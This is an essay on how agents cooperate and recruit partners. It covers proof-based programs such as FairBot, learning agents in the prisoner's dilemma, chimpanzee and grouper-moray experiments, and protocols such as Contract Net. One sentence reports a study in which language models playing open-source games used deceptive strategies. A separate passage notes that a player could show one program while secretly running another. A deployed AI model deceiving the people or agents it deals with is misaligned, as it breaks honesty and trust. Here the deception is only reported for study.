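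Meulemans and colleagues argue that causal reasoning suits an agent that stands outside the system it acts on, but that an agent that is part of the world discards evidence if it ignores what its own choice reveals. A causal theorist can accept all of the forecasts, including the forecast that a copy will do the same, and still deny that they are a reason to cooperate, so more accurate prediction doesn't end the dispute. The theory is also far from producing a working machine. The ideal agents are uncomputable and must all consult the same oracle to predict one another consistently, and Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to lack the grain of truth.

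### Programs that read each other

Two players can avoid the dispute over evidence and causes if each submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses for its player whether to cooperate. The players are in a *program equilibrium* if neither can do better by submitting a different program.

The simplest cooperative program compares the two programs' texts, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This works in a single round between players who care nothing for each other, and it hardly involves prediction. But it is fragile. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation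 of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, the programs will defect if one contains an extra comment, even though comments don't affect what a program does.

A more flexible program could run its opponent's code to see what the opponent will do. However, if the opponent does the same, each program simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one of them cooperates immediately, and each program further up the chain then cooperates too. With ε = 0.1, this takes ten steps on average, and a program that always defects gets an average payoff of 1.4 against Oesterheld's program, less than the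 3 it could get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move.

Barasz and colleagues use proof instead of simulation. Their FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it finds a proof that the other will. Vladimir Slepnev first worked out why. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.

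1. If A is provable, the second FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so by step 1 both are true.
3. Arithmetic can prove step 2 itself, because it follows from how the programs are written. It can therefore prove the sentence "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that whenever a system like this can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can also prove P.
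5. Arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B". Both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

A single proof replaces the endless simulation. If the axioms are sound, no false statement can be proved, so FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It can also recognize a cooperative partner written in another programming language. Its drawback, from a selfish player's point of view, is that it cooperates with programs that would cooperate no matter what. PrudentBot, from the same paper, cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It looks for this second proof in a slightly stronger system, which adds the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

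| What the program does | Against an exact copy | Against FairBot | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| **FairBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| **PrudentBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

No real program can search through infinitely many proofs, but FairBots that only search proofs up to a fixed length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that FairBot, PrudentBot and the randomized simulator all cooperate with one another, as long as PrudentBot's second check allows for the simulator's occasional unconditional cooperation. A program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's also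 cooperates with all three, but CliqueBot cooperates with none of these programs.

These programs depend on transparency. CliqueBot needs a text to compare, and FairBot needs an exact description of its opponent to reason about. A long record of past cooperation wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't prove what the opponent will do next. The code shown must also be the code that runs, so that showing it commits the player as well as informing the opponent. Otherwise, a player could show FairBot, secretly run a program that always defects, and collect 5.

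It also means a player can causally influence the opponent's action, because the opponent's program reads the player's submitted code before acting. A causal decision theorist who expects to face a FairBot therefore has good reason to submit one too. The players also don't have to be alike. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) counts CliqueBot among the program equilibria that rely on similarity, but notes that others, including Barasz and colleagues' approach, can't be understood that way.

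However, transparency doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither could do better against the other by cooperating. Readable code can also mislead. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models play games of this kind by submitting programs, and found both cooperative and deceptive strategies. It is also far harder to prove things about a language model than about a short program, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers.

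### Learning against many kinds of partner

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. The agents couldn't read each other's code and weren't told whether their partner resembled them. In each round, each agent got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and its partner lost 1.

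Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against a fixed strategy made of five random probabilities, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The network had to work out which kind of opponent it faced from the moves alone. Weis and colleagues repeated the training from ten random starting points, and the learning networks converged to cooperating with each other under both a standard trial-and-error method and a new method based on prediction.

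In the new method, the network learns to predict whole games, including its own moves. It then chooses its moves by this rule:

π(*a* | *h*) ∝ *p*(*a* | *h*) · exp(β*Q*(*h*, *a*))

Here *p* is the network's prediction of the agent's next move, given the history *h*. *Q* is the estimated reward that each move will lead to. The agent gets this estimate by using the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, and β sets how strongly the estimate influences its choice. The agent therefore starts from what it expects itself to do and shifts towards moves with higher estimated reward.

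If β is 0, the exponential equals 1 for every move, so the agent does what it predicts it will do and rewards have no effect. Since its first training data are 200,000 games between random fixed strategies, it would keep playing like those strategies. It might predict very well, but it would have no goal in the sense used here.

Weis and colleagues set β to 0.01 in all their experiments, which changes behaviour only slightly. If cooperating were expected to earn 10 points more than defecting, a predicted 50% chance of cooperating would become 52.5%. But the effect can build up over the 30 phases, because the network is retrained each time on games that include the altered behaviour, and its next predictions start from that behaviour. This process is another case of performative prediction. Weis and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, it has stable points where small changes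 to the network wouldn't improve its predictions, but they don't show that these points are cooperative.

Weis and colleagues studied the process in stages to find out why the learners cooperated. They first trained a network only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent during a game and move towards a best response, without any change to the network's weights. This is called *in-context learning* because the network adjusts its behaviour based on the history it has just seen.

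Another agent can exploit this ability to adapt. Weis and colleagues froze the trained network and trained a new one against it, and the new network learned *extortion*, which means making cooperation worthwhile for a partner while keeping the larger share of the gains. Suppose an extortionist cooperates 80% of the time after its partner has cooperated and always defects after its partner has defected. A partner that always cooperates gets 0.6 per round on average, and the extortionist gets 1.2. A partner that always defects soon gets nothing, so an adaptive partner will learn to cooperate despite the unequal split.

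Weis and colleagues then had two extortionists train against each other. Each now faced a partner that rewarded cooperation, and each could adapt. Both cooperated more as a game went on, and this tendency grew with further training until they mostly cooperated. The effect was less stable with the trial-and-error method. Over five seeds, agents trained this way moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection.

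In a variation on the original experiment, Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start of each game whom they were facing, by giving them either the exact probabilities of the partner's fixed strategy or a signal that the partner was another learner. These agents had more information for predicting their partners from the first round, yet they fell into mutual defection.

This probably happened because the label removed the need to adapt. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can use a separate way of playing for learners, and no longer has to discover during the game how its partner responds. Its partner then has much less adaptation to exploit, so the pressure that led to cooperation disappears. Agents trained only against another learner, without any fixed strategies, also ended up defecting, which supports this explanation. That comparison is less clean for the prediction-based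 method, because Weis and colleagues also replaced its initial training data with games of random moves. The experiment used small networks and a single game with two possible moves, so it doesn't establish that larger models will cooperate for the same reason.

### Do these cases refute the argument?

These cases refute the broad claim that prediction can never lead a self-interested agent to cooperate. The previous section's narrower argument still holds, because in each case cooperation disappears when something other than accurate forecasting is removed. The self-predicting agents defect if they start out certain that their choices are unrelated, even though they can predict each other's defection accurately. FairBot defects if it can't see its opponent's code, because it then has no proof. The learners in Weis and colleagues' experiment defected when they had more information about their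 partners.

All three cases require a goal, but the agent itself doesn't always have it. FairBot only follows a rule about proofs, and the goal belongs to whoever submits it for its payoff. The self-predicting agents also need a link between their choices and their partners'. The learners each need to be able to influence what their partner does later in the game. Readable programs also influence their partners, but they do so before the first move, so they can make cooperation worthwhile even in a single round.

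Forecasting and cooperating are less separate in the self-predicting agents, because these agents predict more of the world than usual, including themselves. A better model of its partner may therefore change which action such an agent prefers, even in a one-shot dilemma. The change also depends on evidential reasoning, which the partner model doesn't provide.

None of these agents has to care about its partner, and this limits whom they will cooperate with. PrudentBot defects against a program that always cooperates. Partway through training, Weis and colleagues' learners were already defecting heavily against fixed strategies that didn't reciprocate cooperation. A partner that cannot make its help conditional would get little cooperation from PrudentBot or these learners.

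## Acting together and enlisting help without reading minds

FairBot and the learners in Weis and colleagues' experiment were given partners. An agent standing beside a crate has to get another agent to come, or notice that one has already started and join in. In *Towards a Blueprint for a Social Animal*, the philosophers Stephen Butterfill and Elisabeth Pacherie ask how little a creature needs to understand about others to do this.

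Butterfill and Pacherie design a series of imaginary creatures, a method they take from the philosopher Paul Grice. Each creature can survive as it is, and each new one keeps the abilities of those before it and adds one that overcomes a limit they faced. Butterfill and Pacherie don't claim that any real species closely resembles these creatures or evolved in these steps. Researchers can use such a story to show that certain abilities would be enough for a task, but they need to study animals or machines to find out how well those abilities work.

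### Starting as if help will come

The first creature, Alphonso, can only track goals, which is enough to tell a push from a grasp. On a mountain path he finds one of his kin pushing a boulder that is too heavy for one, and he joins in. The two fall into a rhythm and rock the boulder until it gives way. They coordinate partly because there is only one obvious thing to do with the boulder, and partly through entrainment, the tendency of rhythmic movements to fall into step. Butterfill and Pacherie call moving the boulder a joint goal in a minimal sense. The pushes are coordinated in a way that makes this outcome more likely, though neither creature has any idea of a shared purpose.

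Jackfruit is harder because the two large bunches hang in different trees, and harvesting either takes several creatures. Alphonso picks a bunch and, if he wouldn't lose too much by ending up alone, starts as if help will come. If none comes, he turns to something else. His kin can see which bunch he is after, which makes it more attractive to them, so acting as if help will come makes it more likely to come.

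An agent that can give up early needs much less confidence that a partner will come. In the crate example, two agents that commit to a whole round without seeing each other should lift only if each puts the chance of the other coming at 0.8 or more. If one agent can instead start lifting, wait a tenth of a round, and go back to foraging if nobody has come, a failed attempt yields 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 3 = 2.6, only 0.4 less than foraging throughout. If a partner joins at once, the agent gets 4. With *s* as the chance of that, starting is worthwhile if 4*s* + 2.6(1 − *s*) > 3, or *s* > 2/7 (about 29%). The partner's decision is also easier, because it sees somebody lifting before it decides and so no longer risks lifting alone.

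This works because joining is in the partner's interest. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner that saw Alphonso cooperate first would do best to defect.

### Stand-ins for common knowledge

Some tasks are too dangerous to start alone. If a large pig passes while Alphonso and his kin are gathering mushrooms, they can bring it down only by attacking together. People could rely on common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the pig is there, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Alphonso doesn't represent knowledge, so Butterfill and Pacherie give him two substitutes.

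One is the *salience heuristic*. Alphonso counts on help if the target is noticeable enough and much more noticeable than anything else around. A pig crashing loudly through the undergrowth meets both conditions.

The *triangulation heuristic* covers quieter pigs. Alphonso attacks if he finds that one of his kin is linked both to the pig and to himself, where being linked to something means having a line of sight to it or being visibly affected by it (a startled jump, a twitching nose). A robot could work out whether there is a line of sight from the positions of two bodies and whatever stands between them, without judging what the other creature knows. The heuristic will fail if the other creature is facing the pig but half asleep. Butterfill and Pacherie claim only that the two heuristics often pick out situations in which cleverer creatures would have common knowledge.

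They also describe a case in which the salience heuristic fails. Alphonso and a companion hear a pig coming and hide to ambush it, but two pigs arrive. Neither stands out, and the hunters have no way to settle which one to attack.

### From a cry to a call

Beki, one of Alphonso's descendants, often meets this problem. The pigs excite her and she is frustrated that she can't act, so she cries out or gestures towards one of them. She isn't trying to tell anyone anything, but her reaction draws attention to that pig, which now stands out, and the salience heuristic works again. A cry can also help when only Beki has seen the pig, because it makes the others look, and then the triangulation heuristic applies.

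Over time, Beki's kin notice what tends to follow their cries and start calling to produce those effects. They call to bring another creature closer or direct it at an object, and they keep quiet when calling would spoil the hunt. Butterfill and Pacherie say that the creatures now treat each other as "social tools", a phrase borrowed from developmental psychology. Beki knows what a companion does and how to prompt it, and she uses it much as she might use a stick.

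Beki now uses her cry to recruit help. Learning from consequences is enough for her to do this, without considering what her companion thinks. The cry itself may require even less than such learning, since a stressed cell can also release chemicals that change what its neighbours do.

Thieves can also hear the calls, a risk that Beki's story leaves out at first. Another branch of the family, Bemi's kin, lives where food is scarce and learns to hide finds from stronger rivals, at first by freezing and later by walking past the food as if it weren't there. The Kimi, descendants of both groups, can both call and deceive. They learn to stay silent when rivals are near, and eventually to scare rivals off with false danger calls while gesturing to their own group that there is food.

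Once calls can be false, listeners need to tell honest calls from dishonest ones, and Butterfill and Pacherie suggest that a crude theory of mind might develop to meet this need. They see another limit in planning, because the Kimi hunt by habits that change slowly. If a few of them discover a better way to track prey, the group cannot adopt it quickly.

### Carrying one's own end

In *A minimal architecture for joint action*, Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues (2010) ask what people who are already working together each have to represent. Suppose two people are lifting a picnic basket by its two handles into the boot of a car. One of them represents the goal (the basket in the boot) and her own task (raising her handle), and realises that her task won't achieve the goal by itself. She needn't represent the other person's task, or even think of the other person as an agent with intentions.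 Vesper and colleagues write this as ME + X, where X is whatever does the rest.

People then keep the work on track by monitoring whether it is succeeding and predicting the next moment or so. Vesper and colleagues think people predict a partner's movements with the same internal models they use to control their own. If so, people should be best at predicting themselves. Pianists playing duets with recordings did keep better time with their own earlier playing than with another pianist's.

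Prediction has limits, so the architecture also includes *coordination smoothers*, which reliably make coordination simpler. The basket's two handles may act as a smoother because they suggest where each person should stand. Taking turns is another, as are movements that give a partner something to follow. In one experiment, pianists who could hear less of a duet raised their fingers higher and synchronized their head movements more closely.

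Alphonso at the jackfruit tree has something close to ME + X. He is aware that the job needs a further contribution but needn't know what it is. Butterfill worked on both papers, so their agreement isn't independent support. The papers also cover different stages, since the heuristics help a creature decide whether to start and on which target, while the architecture is mostly about staying in time afterwards.

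Adults often do more than the minimum. When two people sit side by side and respond to different signals on a screen, each makes the kind of mistakes that someone doing both jobs would make, as if they couldn't help representing the other's task. The architecture therefore describes what would be enough, and a machine might work with only that even though people don't. Vesper and colleagues accept that it does little to explain long-term plans, which they leave to accounts such as Bratman's theory of shared intention.

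### Chimpanzees at the rope

Alicia Melis, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, tested whether chimpanzees know when to get help and from whom. *When Your Prey's in a Hole and You Don't Have a Pole* (Yong, 2014) describes her 2006 experiment alongside a later one on fish. Food lay on a platform out of reach, with a rope threaded through it. Pulling both ends together brought the platform in, but pulling only one unthreaded the rope and lost the food. In some trials the ends were 55 centimetres apart, close enough for one chimpanzee to pull both, and in others they were 3 metres apart. A possible partner waited in the next room, behind a door that only the subject could unlock, by pulling out a wooden peg.

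By the second session, the eight chimpanzees opened the door in 97% of the trials where they needed help and 30% of those where they didn't. One chimpanzee never opened the door unnecessarily, while another did so in 83% of trials.

Six of them then chose between two partners, one of whom was much better at the task. They showed no preference on the first day, but on a later day they picked the better partner in 30 of the 34 trials in which they recruited anyone. About three quarters of their choices fitted the rule of keeping the same partner after a success and switching after a failure. A machine could follow this rule by storing only its last partner and whether they succeeded.

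Vesper and colleagues suggest that a chimpanzee in this experiment may have used its partner as a social tool, waiting until it felt the rope tighten and then pulling. An animal that had learned only this rule would also wait in a common test of whether animals understand that they need each other, in which one arrives at the rope before the other. Suchak et al. (2014) call this the critical test, since an animal that understands the task has to wait for its partner. The rule can't explain why the chimpanzees opened the door, because nobody was holding the other end of the rope yet. To open it, they needed something more like ME + X, perhaps a learned link between ropes that are too far apart and the absence of a partner.

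### Groupers and moray eels

Groupers are large reef fish that catch prey in open water. Moray eels slip through crevices and corner prey there. Small fish can hide from a grouper in the coral or flee from a moray into open water, but they have trouble escaping both. Morays hunt at night and rest during the day, which makes it hard for a grouper to hunt with one.

For *Interspecific Communicative and Coordinated Hunting between Groupers and Giant Moray Eels*, Bshary, Hohner and colleagues (2006) followed 14 groupers in the Red Sea for about 400 hours. A grouper would swim up to a resting moray and rapidly shake its head a few centimetres from the moray's. The two hunted together after 70 of 120 such visits (58%), compared with 11 of 38 visits without the signal (29%). The groupers chose when to signal, so the difference may partly reflect how keen they were to hunt. On 14 occasions, a grouper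 whose prey had escaped into a crevice went to a moray within 15 metres, signalled, and seemed to lead it back to the crevice.

Groupers also mark a prey's hiding place by hanging head down above it and shaking their heads. Vail, Manica and Bshary, in *Referential gestures in fish collaborative hunting*, describe groupers and coral trout using this headstand with morays, Napoleon wrasses and octopuses. According to *Fish feat* (2013), an AFP report on that research, a moray or wrasse inspected the place after 31 of the 34 headstands the team saw, though only five ended in a capture.

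Groupers and morays seem to catch more when they hunt together. Groupers spent about 11% of their time with morays but made 6 of their 16 catches during that time, roughly five times as many per hour as they made without a moray. Sixteen catches is a small sample, but a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. The morays caught five fish during joint hunts and none when observed alone in the daytime, when they mostly rested.

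Neither species gives anything up for the other, so the hunt itself is coordination rather than cooperation. Bshary and colleagues class it as *by-product mutualism*, meaning accidental mutual benefit. The grouper's head shake is still recruitment, because it gets a resting eel to start hunting and helps the grouper only through its effect on the eel.

The arrangement also requires no learned roles, because each fish hunts as it would alone. *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups* describes something similar in mixed groups, where goatfish search widely and an octopus mostly decides which of their finds to pursue. Whichever partner catches the prey swallows it whole, so there is no carcass to fight over and groupers can recruit partners without negotiating how to divide it. Bshary and colleagues think that fights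 over the kill are the main reason mammals of different species so rarely hunt together.

### Trout and plastic eels

Field observations can't establish that a grouper signals because it needs help. *Fish choose appropriately when and with whom to collaborate* (2014), by the Cambridge zoologist Alexander Vail with Andrea Manica and Redouan Bshary, adapted Melis's experiment for coral trout, close relatives of the Red Sea groupers. As Yong describes it, the team put eight captive trout in tanks with a life-size plastic moray in a crevice and a plastic prey fish. The prey was either out in the open, where a trout could take it alone, or under a rock. From the first day, the trout tried to recruit the eel far more often when the prey was hidden. According to the University of Cambridge, they did so in 83% of cases where they needed help, and were better than the chimpanzees at learning when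 they didn't need it.

The fish then chose between two model eels. One came forward to flush out the prey, while the other stayed in its crevice, according to Yong, or swam the opposite way, according to the university. Over six trials on the first day, the trout chose each eel equally often. On the second day, they chose the helpful one about five times out of six. The university reports six fish in this part, probably because the team matched Melis's numbers in both experiments.

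The chimpanzees' rule of keeping a successful partner and dropping a failing one does not easily explain the trout's first day. If one eel always helped and the other never did, a trout following this rule would choose wrongly at most once, so it would pick the helpful eel in at least five of the six trials that day. The trout took longer to settle on the helpful eel. A running score for each eel, like the one that could store Diau's reciprocal credence, would fit better if each hunt changed the score only a little. Neither the score nor the rule requires any view of what the partner wants.

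The comparison with chimpanzees isn't quite fair to either species. Vail told Yong that the trout were doing something natural that they had practised all their lives, whereas rope-pulling was fairly new to the chimpanzees. But the chimpanzees had extensive training in each part of their task, and the trout had none. The trout came from the wild and may have learned years earlier to fetch an eel when prey hides, so their behaviour on the first day shows that they had the skill but not how they got it. Only the preference between the two eels must have developed in the tank.

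### Is it only association?

Bshary and colleagues proposed in 2006 that associative learning could explain the joint hunts. Each species would learn to connect the other's company with more food. A moray might respond to the head shake as Pavlov's dogs responded to the bell, without taking it as an invitation. The grouper could likewise learn to shake its head at eels because doing so tends to lead to food.

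Vail told Yong that his "hunch is that the groupers have an idea of what's going on", and aquarium experiments have since given him some support. *Intentional communication in a fish* (Vail, Bshary and colleagues, 2015) reports that the groupers adjusted their signals to whether the moray was attending, and changed what they did according to how it reacted. This counts against the signal being a fixed reflex triggered whenever prey hides.

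It doesn't count against learning, though, because a trout might have learned that signals work when an eel's head is pointing its way and fail otherwise. Joshua Plotnik, who studies cooperation in elephants, similarly told Yong that learning could produce much of the behaviour in the partner-choice results without more complex thought. An experiment could separate the explanations by putting an eel behind a new kind of screen, so that it faces the trout but can't see it. A trout relying on the direction of the head would go on signalling.

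Bshary, Gingins and Vail, in *Social cognition in fishes*, call associative learning paramount for fish but argue that some fish go beyond conditioning. Their clearest example does not involve recruitment. Males of one cichlid species can watch other males fight and work out which of two is dominant, even if they have never seen those two fight each other.

The dispute matters less for building artificial agents than for understanding fish. A trout can have a goal for the eel's behaviour and still have learned by association which signals achieve it, like Beki after she gained control of her calls. Neither side's account requires the trout to attribute beliefs to the eel. In *Fishy Cooperation*, de Waal (2006) suggests that people overestimate how much intelligence complex behaviour requires because they explain their own behaviour in cognitively demanding terms. He also notes that recruitment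 is common among animals.

### The lionfish signal

Observers can also see recruitment where there may be none. In 2014, Lönnstedt, Ferrari and Chivers reported that zebra lionfish flare their fins to invite a partner to hunt, then take turns striking at the prey. In his article, Yong mentions a "Let's hunt" signal in lionfish as another sign of fish intelligence.

In *No evidence for conspecific recruitment for cooperative hunting in lionfish Pterois miles*, Sarhan and Bshary (2021) looked for the signal in another lionfish species in the Red Sea. They often saw the fin flaring, but the fish didn't direct it at a partner and seemed to use it for swimming in tight spaces.

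The turn-taking may have a similar explanation. If two lionfish corner prey in a rectangular tank, the nearer one strikes and the survivors flee to the other corner, where the second lionfish is nearer. Sarhan and Bshary (2023), in *No evidence that lionfish Pterois miles coordinate and reciprocate during hunts*, tested this with food on a branched stick that they moved between two openings. The 12 pairs alternated about as often as chance would predict when the move took 5 seconds, and less often than that when it took 15. The rate of turn-taking depended on how the food moved, which it shouldn't if the fish were deliberately sharing. In a separate experiment, 23 pairs with a choice of three prey tanks spent no more time together near them than they would have by moving independently.

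These results concern a different species, so they don't refute the 2014 claim. However, Sarhan and Bshary note that others had questioned the data behind that claim, partly because the samples were smaller than reported, and that the original videos are unavailable. The journal published an expression of concern but stood by the paper.

### A test for recruitment

These studies suggest a four-part test that depends only on behaviour, so it can be applied to a fish, a chimpanzee or a program. Each part rules out something simpler.

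| The agent… | This rules out… | Coral trout |
|---|---|---|
| calls when it needs help | an agent that never enlists anyone | Passed |
| refrains when it doesn't | an agent that calls all the time | Passed |
| prefers better partners | an agent for which any partner will do | Passed on the second day |
| carries the skill over to new partners or tasks | a routine that works in only one setting | Largely untested |

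The first two parts should be scored together, because an agent that calls constantly would score perfectly on the first. A fairer score is the rate of calling when help is needed minus the rate when it isn't. By this measure, the constant caller gets zero, and Melis's chimpanzees in their second session get 67 percentage points. The agent must want the goal in both conditions. Bshary and colleagues gave six groupers a fish to eat and saw no signalling from them for the next two hours, but a full grouper has no reason to hunt. Vail's exposed prey is the better check, since a trout can want it and catch it alone. The lionfish show the need for one more control, removing the partner, because a supposed call that continues unchanged without a partner probably isn't a call.

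For the third part, the partners should differ as little as possible except in how much they help. The two partners in Melis's study also differed in size, age and rank. But the chimpanzees' preference appeared only after they had worked with both, which makes it less likely that they simply liked one more. Swapping the partners' roles halfway through would be a stronger check.

An agent could pass these three parts with one rule for when to call and one score per partner. Passing the fourth depends on how general the rule is. "Shake your head at a moray when prey is in a hole" works only on a reef. "Get help when your own efforts can't reach the goal" would work almost anywhere, and is close to what ME + X describes. The chimpanzees showed some of this generality, since they had learned about the door and the rope separately and most combined the two without being taught to.

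The evidence on trout is thinner. They signalled to plastic eels, which they can't have met in the sea, but realistic models of morays may simply trigger their usual behaviour. Headstands also attract wrasses and octopuses, so the signal works on several species, but wild groupers could have known all of them for years. *Dynamic color change in the grouper Variola louti during interspecific interactions* describes another grouper species that hunts this way, with two previously unreported partners. This shows that the behaviour is widespread, but not that any individual fish used a skill learned with one partner on another. To test that, researchers could see whether trout that have hunted with eels learn to signal to a helper unlike anything on a reef, such as a mechanical arm that lifts rocks, faster than trout that have never hunted with an eel.

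## Can artificial agents learn to recruit?

Programmers can write the steps for recruiting other agents into a protocol, a fixed set of rules for exchanging messages. An agent can also learn to recruit from reward, as Beki learned what her cries could achieve. A language model may ask for help because people do so in the text it learned from, even if nobody has told it to find helpers.

### Recruitment by protocol

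*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for computers in a network to share work by inviting bids. The computer with a task to assign is the manager for that task, and the computer that takes it on is the contractor. A computer can manage one task while working as a contractor on another.

Suppose the computers are warehouse robots, and one of them finds a crate that it can't lift alone.

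1. It broadcasts an announcement with four parts: a short description of the task, the conditions a helper must meet (a gripper and a position in the same hall), the information a bid must contain (distance and battery charge), and a deadline of ten seconds.
2. Four robots receive the announcement. One has no gripper and ignores it. Another is busy, and only idle robots may bid. The remaining two bid, one from 15 metres away with 30% charge and the other from 40 metres away with 90%.
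3. The manager ranks the bids by a rule that its programmer wrote. If the rule is "the nearest robot with at least half its charge", it awards the job to the robot 40 metres away.
4. That robot does the work and reports back. It can also announce part of the work as a new task, and so become a manager itself.

Both sides choose, because an idle robot that hears several announcements ranks them and bids on the best. Smith tried this in a simulated network that mapped vehicle traffic. Sensors picked the nearest manager to avoid communication problems, and managers picked a set of sensors that covered their area with a good mix of types. Neither side had to know how the other chose.

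A manager that gets no bids can't tell why, so Smith lets it demand an immediate reply. The other agents then answer that they are busy, that they are ineligible, or that they ranked the task too low. If they are all busy, the manager can wait and try again, and if they are all ineligible, it can relax its conditions. These answers serve the same purpose as a critique in a negotiation.

The protocol doesn't explain why an agent would help. Smith's computers all work on parts of one problem, and their bids are binding. A robot with its own goal might exaggerate its battery charge to win an attractive job, or never bid because it gains more by foraging.

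*The Cooperative Problem-Solving Process* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1999) presents a four-stage model of cooperation among agents that aren't helpful by nature. In the first stage, recognition, an agent has a goal that it can't or would rather not achieve alone, and believes that some group could achieve it. The agent then tries to form a team by asking for help. If it succeeds, the team negotiates a plan. Finally, the members support one another while carrying out the plan.

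Wooldridge and Jennings found these stages in existing systems, including the Contract Net, but they define each stage by what the agents believe and want. For example, a team has formed when its members mutually believe that they can reach the goal together and that each of them is committed to it. Mutual belief has the same endless layers as common knowledge, so it is far beyond a creature like Alphonso. The Contract Net completes the same stages using messages and ranking rules. Its manager can also broadcast to helpers it has never heard of, whereas Wooldridge and Jennings's recruiter must already have a particular group in mind, a requirement they admit may be too strong.

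Wooldridge and Jennings bring in beliefs and goals because, they argue, an observer can't tell from actions alone whether people are cooperating. If it starts to rain in a park, everyone may run to the same tree for shelter. A troupe of dancers may make exactly the same movements because their choreography ends at the tree, but only the dancers are cooperating. The argument holds for an observer who just watches, but an experimenter could tell the two groups apart by putting up a second shelter. People who want to stay dry would then run to whichever was nearer, and the dancers would still go to the tree.

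### An offer that changes the answer

Wooldridge and Jennings leave open why a group would agree to help, because the reasons differ from case to case. In the crate example, the reason has to be a better expected payoff. A partner that puts the chance of the recruiter coming at *p* = 0.5 will turn down a bare request. The promise of 4 that made lifting safe would change its answer, but a smaller one is enough. With an enforceable guarantee of *g*, paid if the partner lifts and the recruiter fails to come, the partner can expect

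0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (*g* − 1) = 1.5 + 0.5*g*

from lifting, which is more than 3 if *g* is above 3. For other values of *p* below 0.8, the guarantee has to exceed (4 − 5*p*)/(1 − *p*). A more doubtful partner, with *p* = 0.2, needs more than 3.75. No partner needs more than a little over 4, so a recruiter that offers 4.1 doesn't have to know how much its partner doubts it.

Any guarantee above 3 leaves the recruiter with less than zero if it deserts a partner that is lifting, so, as with the promise of 4, it never has to pay.

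Other offers would leave the recruiter with less than the guarantee does. The recruiter could pay its partner for lifting whether or not it comes too. At *p* = 0.5, that payment would have to exceed 1.5, which leaves the recruiter less than 2.5 when both lift. It could instead offer a larger share of the crate, but the partner would need more than 8 of the 10, and the recruiter would keep less than 1 after the effort of lifting. In both cases the recruiter would do better by foraging. Under the guarantee, the recruiter pays only if the partner lifts alone, which it can prevent by turning up.

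A guarantee from one side isn't enough in the prisoner's dilemma. It protects the partner from betrayal, but the partner can still get 5 instead of 3 by betraying the recruiter. Both players would have to promise more than 2 to a partner they betray. Defecting against a cooperator would then yield less than 3, and cooperating would be the best response whatever the other player did.

To make these offers, a recruiter needs information about what its partner gains and loses by each action, but not about what the partner believes. It also has to devise the offer, but here a programmer did that.

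### Learning from reward

In *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation*, Williams (2006) gave simulated creatures ready-made signals and let them learn when to use each one. The creatures lived in tribes and competed to stack numbered bricks into towers. Each creature had one neural network for choosing actions and another for choosing signals. Some signals were commands, which listeners didn't always obey. Another kind of signal let the commander know whether obeying had turned out well for the listener.

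The creatures learned to use the signals in ways that made their tribes more efficient, though Williams also found that extra information could do harm. Williams decided which creatures could command which others, for example by age or past performance, so they learned when to give a command but didn't have to learn how to give listeners a reason to help.

*Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that had to recruit teammates to win a prize. Each game had five agents with different weights, averaging about 6, and a team needed a total weight of at least 15 to win. In each round, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a way to divide the prize. If every proposed member accepted, the division was final and agents outside the team got nothing. If any member declined, either another round began or the game ended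 and no one got anything.

Each agent learned separately, from its own rewards, over 500,000 games with 150 sets of weights. Bachrach and colleagues then tested the agents on 50 new sets and compared them with a simple bot that picked a workable team at random and offered each member a share proportional to its weight. On average, the learners' earnings exceeded the bot's at the same weight by 2.5% of the total prize, a modest advantage given that an equal share would be 20%.

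An agent's weight is a poor guide to what it can demand as a partner. Bachrach and colleagues give the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a government needs 50. Any two parties can govern together, so the smallest is as useful a partner as the others. The *Shapley value* measures this kind of bargaining power. An agent's Shapley value is the share of all the possible orders of joining a team in which its arrival turns a losing team into a winning one. In the parliament, each party's value is one third.

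The learners' average earnings came close to their Shapley values, although nobody had programmed them to aim for this. When some agents were much more powerful than others, the learners divided the prize more equally than the Shapley values predict. Giving them the values as extra information didn't change this pattern, so they weren't misjudging their own strength. Bachrach and colleagues think the cause is the learning process, in which every agent has to adapt to others that are also changing.

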